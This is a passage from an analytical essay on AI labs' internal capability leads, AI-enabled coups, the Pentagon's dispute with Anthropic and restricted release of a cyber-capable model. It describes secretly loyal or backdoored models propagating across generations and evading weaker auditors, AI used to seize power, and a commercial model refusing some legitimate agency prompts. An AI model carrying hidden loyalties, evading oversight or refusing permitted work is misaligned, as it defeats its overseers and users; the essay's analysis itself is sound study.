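The gap looks larger when measured by task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Recent estimates suggest that the task horizon doubles about every four months.

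| Delay | Gap on the Epoch index | Gap in task horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 14 × 0.5 = 7 points | 2^(6 ÷ 4), or about 2.8 times |
| One year | 14 points | 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8 times |

If the best public model could manage ten-hour tasks, a six-month delay in public release would mean insiders had a model that could manage 28-hour tasks. With a one-year delay, their model could manage 80-hour tasks, or about two working weeks.

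These figures hold only if the company's internal models improve as fast as the released models used to calculate the trends, and if no other company releases an equally good model in the meantime. The second is a strong assumption in an industry with several leading developers. A task horizon 2.8 times as long also does not make a model 2.8 times as useful, because researchers measure task horizons mostly on software tasks, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

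If the delay stays at six months, insiders stay 7 points ahead on the index, and their task horizon stays 2.8 times as long. The difference in hours grows from 18 in the example above to about 145 a year later, because both horizons become eight times as long. But insiders' lead on the index grows only if the delay lengthens or their research speeds up.

### Whether a lead grows

Stix and colleagues use a calculation to show how an internal model could speed up research. They take an estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, so developers can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the training computation. They then suppose that one company's internal model raises this factor to 9. The company would then make a year's ordinary progress in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3.

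The paper calls this tripling the rate of progress because the yearly factor rises from 3 to 9. This is the same as doing research at twice the speed. Three times the speed would give a yearly factor of 27.

If a rival starts level with this company and continues at the ordinary speed, it falls behind by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two. But if the rival gets an equally helpful model six months after the company does, the gap stops growing at a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3. The lead keeps growing only while rivals lack the same help, so a company has a reason to withhold a model that is good at AI research, because selling it would speed up its rivals too. A company can also sell the model with that ability restricted, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1.

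*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues from the same month, describes this process year by year. Stix and colleagues cite its estimate that by early 2026 AI could speed up algorithmic progress by 50 percent. If only one company had such help, it would make eighteen months of ordinary progress in a year and gain six months on its rivals.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company did not find the sustained doubling of research speed that Stix and colleagues' example requires.

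The two findings are compatible. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Some of the remaining work, such as waiting for long experiments to finish, may also be the slowest. Even without a doubling, there could still be a smaller speed-up like the one in *AI 2027*, and Claude's share of the work rose a great deal in six months.

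The larger disagreement is about what happens when each model helps to build a better one. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. If each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the gaps between generations might be 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, and progress accelerates. If each takes three times as much work, the gaps would be 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Computing power is another limit, because a company can copy its AI researchers but the copies must share its chips for their experiments.

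Davidson thinks rapid acceleration is quite likely. Davidson and colleagues cite his estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is nine times the usual speed. A company four months ahead would then have a lead as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The slower research of 2026 neither contradicts nor supports this estimate, which applies only after full automation.

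Rivals have so far kept any one company from staying ahead for long. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in which company had the best released model, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds only about 2 points on the index. This is the best available evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, but it covers only released models.

The public lead can change hands even if one company always has the best internal model. Suppose company A is always two months ahead of company B internally. Both release their best model every six months, with B releasing three months after A. B's model is better than the one A released three months earlier, so B takes the public lead until A's next release three months later. Rivals may also find a withheld model harder to match, since they can't study its answers or train on them.

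Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall. By their figures, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, so fewer companies will be able to pay for one, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. But they also note that the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, so in two years a rival could equal today's best model with about a ninth of the computation. This protects the public from a permanent monopoly on any one capability, but not from a leader that does something irreversible before rivals catch up.

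### Who controls an AI workforce

A company that leads in AI gains power, which is normally shared among thousands of people with different interests. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned that advanced AI could transfer this power to one or two of those people.

Today many employees need the best model to do their jobs. If AI takes over the research, a company may restrict the model to a few senior people, and its chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring on the grounds that it saves time. The executive could also assign more of the company's chips to private projects. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run about 10^23 calculations a second. Nobody knows how many a human brain does, and estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could therefore run between a million and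 ten billion copies of a human-level worker. Even a million would be far more than any AI company employs.

People who give orders depend on other people to carry them out. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, officials resign, and employees talk to journalists. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check if developers give it "singular loyalty", meaning loyalty to a single person. They don't think this would happen by default, because lawmakers and the press would look closely at any AI in the army or the government, but it might happen through haste or ambiguity. In one of their examples, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state. No one has settled which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

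Secret loyalty would be harder to prevent. A system with a secret loyalty seems to serve its users or the law while working for someone else. An executive whose company had automated its research could order the AI systems doing that research to build this loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on when it helped to build its successor, and so on until the army was using a model that had it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real behaviour until a signal appears. In 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and producing it took a lot of technical work. Training a model to serve one person's interests flexibly in new situations would be much harder than training it to respond to a signal.

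Auditors could look for secret loyalties, and their tools will improve as well. But they would be at a disadvantage if the company kept its best model to itself and they had to examine that model with weaker ones. Withholding a model therefore adds to the danger of secret loyalties even when nobody uses it to attack anyone.

The obvious objection is that employees would refuse to help or would report what they saw. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation would eventually leave few employees involved, and that until then staff would struggle to resist a determined chief executive. The first point did not yet apply to Anthropic in 2026, where people still led most of the research and supervised the rest, so a plot of this kind would have needed many of them to cooperate or fail to notice. Staff at the leading companies have also been willing to talk to journalists, as they did to Mills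 that year. An AI system might refuse as well, as Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to do, although a leader with access to a version without safeguards could avoid this.

### From capability to control

A company with the best AI still lacks a government's soldiers, police and courts, and people are not in the habit of obeying it. Stix and colleagues describe how such a company could slowly come to control a country anyway. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model, perhaps because they fear leaks. At first they use it to help the business. Later they use it to predict how opponents will behave, write persuasive messages and plan, without the assistants and paperwork that usually expose such schemes. Meanwhile the government comes to rely on the company for strategic work. The executive could end up making decisions that belong to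 elected officials without ever deciding to seize power.

Stix and colleagues think outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect. If the company's progress came from better software, it would not need to build new data centres, which are the usual sign of a large AI project. Their claim seems overstated. Running millions of AI workers takes a great many chips, and unless the company had spare ones, it would have to take them from paying customers, who would notice slower service or tighter limits. Those signs would be ambiguous, since an ordinary chip shortage would have much the same effects.

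Davidson and colleagues describe faster routes, some of which depend on withholding much more than others.

| Route to power | What it requires | How much withholding matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader orders military AI to take over | An army that relies on autonomous weapons loyal to that leader | Little, because the weapons could run on a model that anyone can buy |
| Secretly loyal military AI takes over | Tampering that every auditor misses | Somewhat, because auditors with weaker models are more likely to miss it |
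| A small group hacks military robots | Robots already in service, and much better hacking than the defenders can stop | A great deal, because defenders with the same model could fix the flaws first |
| A small group builds weapons in secret | Factories and materials as well as designs | A great deal for the designs, less for the factories |
| A head of state removes checks on the office | Legal and political advice, and AI to replace unwilling officials | A great deal for the advice, little for replacing officials |

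Tom Davidson argued in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, that a coup can succeed with only a minority of the armed forces. Filan asked why someone with a third of the forces wouldn't lose to the other two thirds, and Davidson answered with an argument from *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis each tries to join the side that the others will join. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them can win, because soldiers who oppose the coup don't know how many others do too. Davidson suggested that, by the same logic, it might be enough for 10 percent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

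That last condition matters most. Designers might well tell military AI to stay out of political disputes, which would help the plotters even though it seems cautious. If designers instead trained it to defend the constitutional government, 10 percent would probably not be enough. But AI that intervenes in constitutional crises has its own dangers, since someone has to decide in advance which orders it should treat as illegal.

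The historical evidence for the wider argument is mixed. Davidson told Filan that military coups are very rare in established democracies. He was more worried about elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, citing Venezuela and Hungary. Such leaders need supporters, who need a cause to believe in and may refuse to go too far. AI officials would not impose these limits. This route seems the most realistic because it starts from powers that a head of state already has, but it depends less on an AI company's secret model than on which AI systems a government buys and how it uses them.

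A further objection is that safeguards won't stop a powerful leader, who can remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that a leader cannot remove some protections alone, such as limits that a company builds into the systems it sells to a government. Others, they argue, are harder to abolish once people are used to them. They add that some leaders might never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity came up. This is a reasonable case for making a coup harder, but the safeguards offer the least protection against a leader who has already decided to attempt one.

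Davidson and colleagues argue that having several developers does not remove the danger. Rival companies can check each other's models for secret loyalties, and none is far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. But a head of state could still order AI loyal to one person from any of them. A single national project would be worse, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to inspect its work, and the army would depend on one supplier.

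Davidson and colleagues would keep the ability to design weapons away from the public, and would at first share advanced hacking tools only with those who protect critical systems. They most strongly oppose letting a single company or office have sole use of a dangerous capability. Sharing a withheld model with several independent bodies lowers the risk of a coup, even if the public never gets to use the model. But sharing it only with the head of state or the army may raise that risk, because they are among those best placed to carry out a coup.

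## 2024 to March 2026: defence contracts and government partnerships

When Davidson and colleagues published their warning about coups in April 2025, several American developers were already supplying the armed forces. As recently as the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules had banned all military use.

In January 2024 The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. The company still banned using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, but said some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Other developers soon made similar changes.

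| Date | Developer | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on military use |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let US defence agencies and their contractors use its open-weight Llama models, whose terms otherwise forbid military use |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Offered Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir, on Amazon's cloud for secret data |
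| December 2024 | OpenAI | Agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that detect and stop hostile drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms |
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and xAI | Won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each |

Meta's decision probably did the least to concentrate power. An agency that downloads Llama can keep running it without Meta, and anyone else can download the same weights. Anthropic, by contrast, supplied a closed model through other companies.

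Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's defence work comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. The July 2025 award was for two years, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government.

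### A model its developer cannot watch

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow human values and intentions, running software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and making customers accept a usage policy. According to the California court, the monitoring software in Claude Gov, the government version, cannot affect what the model does and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

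These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer had used Claude Gov for something the contract banned, Anthropic could not have stopped it by technical means and probably would not have found out.

Agencies have practical reasons to want looser terms. A filter that makes sense for the public can get in the way of people whose job is to study pathogens. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to resolve the problem.

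Classified use removes most of the outside scrutiny that a public product gets. Outsiders had black-box access to GPT-4 when it came out, but they cannot query Claude Gov, and the people who see its answers are not allowed to discuss them. Even the developer cannot see how its customer uses the model. Members of Congress and inspectors general can examine classified programmes, but they cannot freely publish what they learn.

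Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, it and the cloud companies run security tests and evaluations that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. This is a real check on the developer by people it doesn't control, and few academics could match it. But because the Pentagon also uses the models, it has good reason to find out whether they work and much less reason to ask whether the military should be using them for a given task.

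### How a partnership could concentrate influence

A defence partnership could shift power towards the government, the developer or both. The evidence for each step varies.

| Possible route to influence | Documented | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government gets a less restricted model | The Pentagon used Claude Gov on looser terms than the public had | That this gave officials a lasting advantage |
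| Secrecy hides how officials use it | Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts | That officials used it for something illegitimate |
| The government comes to depend on the developer | The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude | That Anthropic could turn this into a say over policy |
| The developer comes to depend on the government | Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 | That other developers give in for fear of similar losses |
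| Contractors spread the dependence | Contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government | That they then press for rules that suit their supplier |

The court described Claude Gov as having fewer restrictions than the public model, not greater ability, so its use is weak evidence that officials have more capable AI than the public does. Officials could still have exclusive access in a narrower sense, if Claude Gov will do a task that the public model refuses and no competitor's model will do.

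The contracts themselves gave the Pentagon little financial leverage. An award of up to $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.7 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic said it had in February 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so its whole $200 million award would have been less than 1 percent of that even if the Pentagon had spent it in a single year.

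The government's leverage over Anthropic came mainly from others who do business with the government. Anthropic told the California court that if it could not work with any federal agency or defence contractor, its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the award. The estimate was Anthropic's own, and a large figure helped its case, but the government did not rebut it. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

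### "All lawful uses"

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

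According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide, and the word "lawful" allows more than it might seem to.

American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole population. He told the Pentagon that existing law was not written with this in mind. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore permit any surveillance that the law does not prohibit.

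Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic objected to such weapons mainly on practical grounds, saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic may know more than the Pentagon about Claude's reliability, since it trained the model and has studied how it fails.

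The Pentagon's case was about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over them. According to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The California court noted that this was an offer to relax a restriction, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, Michael had identified a real problem, because a commander who must phone a company during a battle depends on the judgment of unelected executives.

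The argument for leaving such decisions to the government does not depend on trusting this administration, because voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but neither can dismiss the head of a private AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

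Amodei accepted part of this argument. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He held that a company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses without claiming a right to run the army. But if every capable supplier refused the same use, refusing would have much the same practical effect as claiming that right. The Pentagon was not in that position, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

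The two sides also disagreed about a military operation. Press articles that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while speaking to a software vendor that served the Pentagon. The administrative record did not show whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal, that it was moral or that Claude could do the job. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

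### The measures against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential. The California court later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to the government.

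Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a contractor from using Claude even to answer customer emails.

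Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access within days. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and two days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

Michael supplied the justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". That email is hard to reconcile with a genuine belief that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

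### The terms OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use them for all lawful purposes, the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or let its models direct autonomous weapons. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. A few days later it announced additional wording barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

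These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the published wording on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit would relax too. OpenAI relied more on technical control, since a developer that runs its model in the cloud can keep its filters working. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his view is hardly neutral, but outsiders cannot check which of them is right because OpenAI published only extracts of the contract and the work is classified.

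If OpenAI's safeguards work as it described, the agreement gives OpenAI more practical power over military use than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic had strict rules but could not enforce them. The Pentagon nevertheless accepted OpenAI's arrangement, perhaps because OpenAI agreed in principle that the law sets the limit.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case challenged the designation under Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The court suspended all these measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

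The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

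| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work lawful |

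In the California case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into installed models and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Something like this is technically possible. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues described are one form, and tests could miss them. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

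That left trust as the only reason specific to Anthropic. The court found that the government had lost trust in the company because of its public criticism, and ruled that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for speech. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with the company. But the court rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

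The majority in the appeals case relied largely on the word "manipulate" in FASCSA. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they thought the law applied to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Judge Henderson dissented and, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), thought the law required malicious intent.

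The majority's evidence that Claude might fail the military was fairly weak. According to Steptoe, it consisted of Claude's refusals at one agency and Anthropic's objection to an operation. The California court had found that the refusals came from the commercial model and that Anthropic helped resolve them. It had also found it undisputed that Anthropic told the Pentagon it did not object to the operation. But the majority did not need strong evidence, because it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security.

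Lawyers have mostly attributed the two results to differences between the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it. The differences between the laws explain why the courts disagreed about the definition of a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. From much the same record, one court concluded that the Pentagon was punishing criticism and the other that it was reacting to a refused contract term.

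The appeals ruling may matter more for other developers than for Anthropic. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If this counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any of them when a refusal conflicts with its wishes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly warns that the government could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, while Congress's words point to different threats.

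On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. With the case still pending in late November 2026, the California injunction protected Anthropic from the broader measures, but the FASCSA exclusion still applied to Pentagon work.

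### Who sets the limits on military use

The two courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that objects, but not whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A company's usage policy binds the military only if the military agrees to it. Anthropic's two limits lasted for about two years because the Pentagon accepted them. The Pentagon objected only after it had adopted a different standard. A contract can protect a limit while it is in force, but the stronger party can demand new terms when it wants a new service. The supplier can then withdraw, but it loses far more money if the government can also stop defence contractors from using the supplier's product in their work for the Pentagon.

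The dispute is therefore poor evidence that AI companies will control governments through defence work. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and the Pentagon needed months to replace it, yet Anthropic could not use that dependence to get the Pentagon to accept two restrictions. The dispute is better evidence that an administration can pressure developers into relaxing their rules. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that the government's later export controls on Claude models could also be used to discipline companies.

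Having more suppliers would make the government less dependent on any one of them, but it would not protect the public from the government. With four companies under contract, the Pentagon can turn to whichever objects least. This gives each company a reason to object less, even if all four privately share the same concerns.

Congress could set a limit that applied to every supplier and did not depend on an executive's conscience or a company's bargaining position. This would also address the Pentagon's best argument, because elected representatives would have made the decision. But someone with access would still have to check that officials obeyed a law on classified use. Anthropic could not check this for its own contract, and most of the public will never see the evidence.

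## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and its selected users

On 7 April 2026, four weeks after it sued the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything as capable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

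OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared harms that nobody had yet seen, whereas Anthropic could name programs in which Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws. Anthropic also published a system card, although most readers could not use the model.

### What Anthropic claimed

To break into a computer, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program that makes an attack possible, and an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

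*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. To avoid finding the same vulnerability hundreds of times, they ran many copies of the model and gave each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a vulnerability. Another copy then checked the reports and discarded trivial ones.

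One of the mistakes had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the bytes they send each other, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. Because the numbers return to zero after about four billion, an attacker could choose a start that OpenBSD's arithmetic treated as both very low and very high. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. The thousand runs that found this and several dozen other problems cost less than $20,000 in total.

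Anthropic was more worried about exploits. Its researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, to turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a working one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

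Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help. If they are right, other developers will reach the same level by making similar improvements to their own models, so Anthropic could only delay the spread of this capability.

Some of Anthropic's examples were less alarming than they first seemed. The announcement featured a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. But Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD vulnerability let an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it.

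Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of vulnerabilities, because more than 99 percent were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the report was already written, in the same form, when the hash was published. A matching hash does not show that the vulnerability is serious, or even real.

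### Who got access

Anthropic named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million per organisation if shared equally. It donated another $4 million to groups that support open-source software. The credits mainly paid for computing, while the donations could pay for people to check reports and make repairs. A shortage of people soon became the main problem, so the money would probably have done more good if Anthropic had given less of it as credits and more as donations.

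The selection left out many people who defend software. All the named partners were American, and none was a government, although Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials and let the UK AI Security Institute test it. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs could apply for access through a separate scheme. Independent security researchers had no comparable route to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic planned to let them apply for exemptions from the safeguards on a weaker public model.

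On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains more clearly than the April announcement how the company chose them. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have software that could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been poorly represented in April.

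Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the true number is only 200,000, the 200 or so organisations with access in June made up about 0.1 percent of that total.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described plans to admit far more people by extending an existing programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison notes that individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government-issued document. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), it can also analyse programs without their source code, unlike the standard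 version.

In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a scheme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in companies' software. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) presents it as a direct competitor to Anthropic's scheme. Three of Daybreak's launch partners already belonged to Project Glasswing, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

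| Scheme | Model | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing, April | Mythos Preview, which the public could not use | About 50 organisations |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, April | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of a public model | Vetted security professionals |
| Daybreak, May | GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards | General users |
| Daybreak, May | GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions | Verified defenders |
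| Daybreak, May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for simulated attacks | Approved specialists |
| Project Glasswing, June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations |

OpenAI mostly restricted what people could do with models that were already public. Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its ability to write ordinary software, which posed no particular danger. OpenAI's approach therefore leaves most users with a smaller capability gap, but it relies more on safeguards, because anyone who gets around them can use the model for attacks.

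The two approaches later became more alike. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access in August, and Anthropic opened three in October.

### The argument for giving defenders a head start

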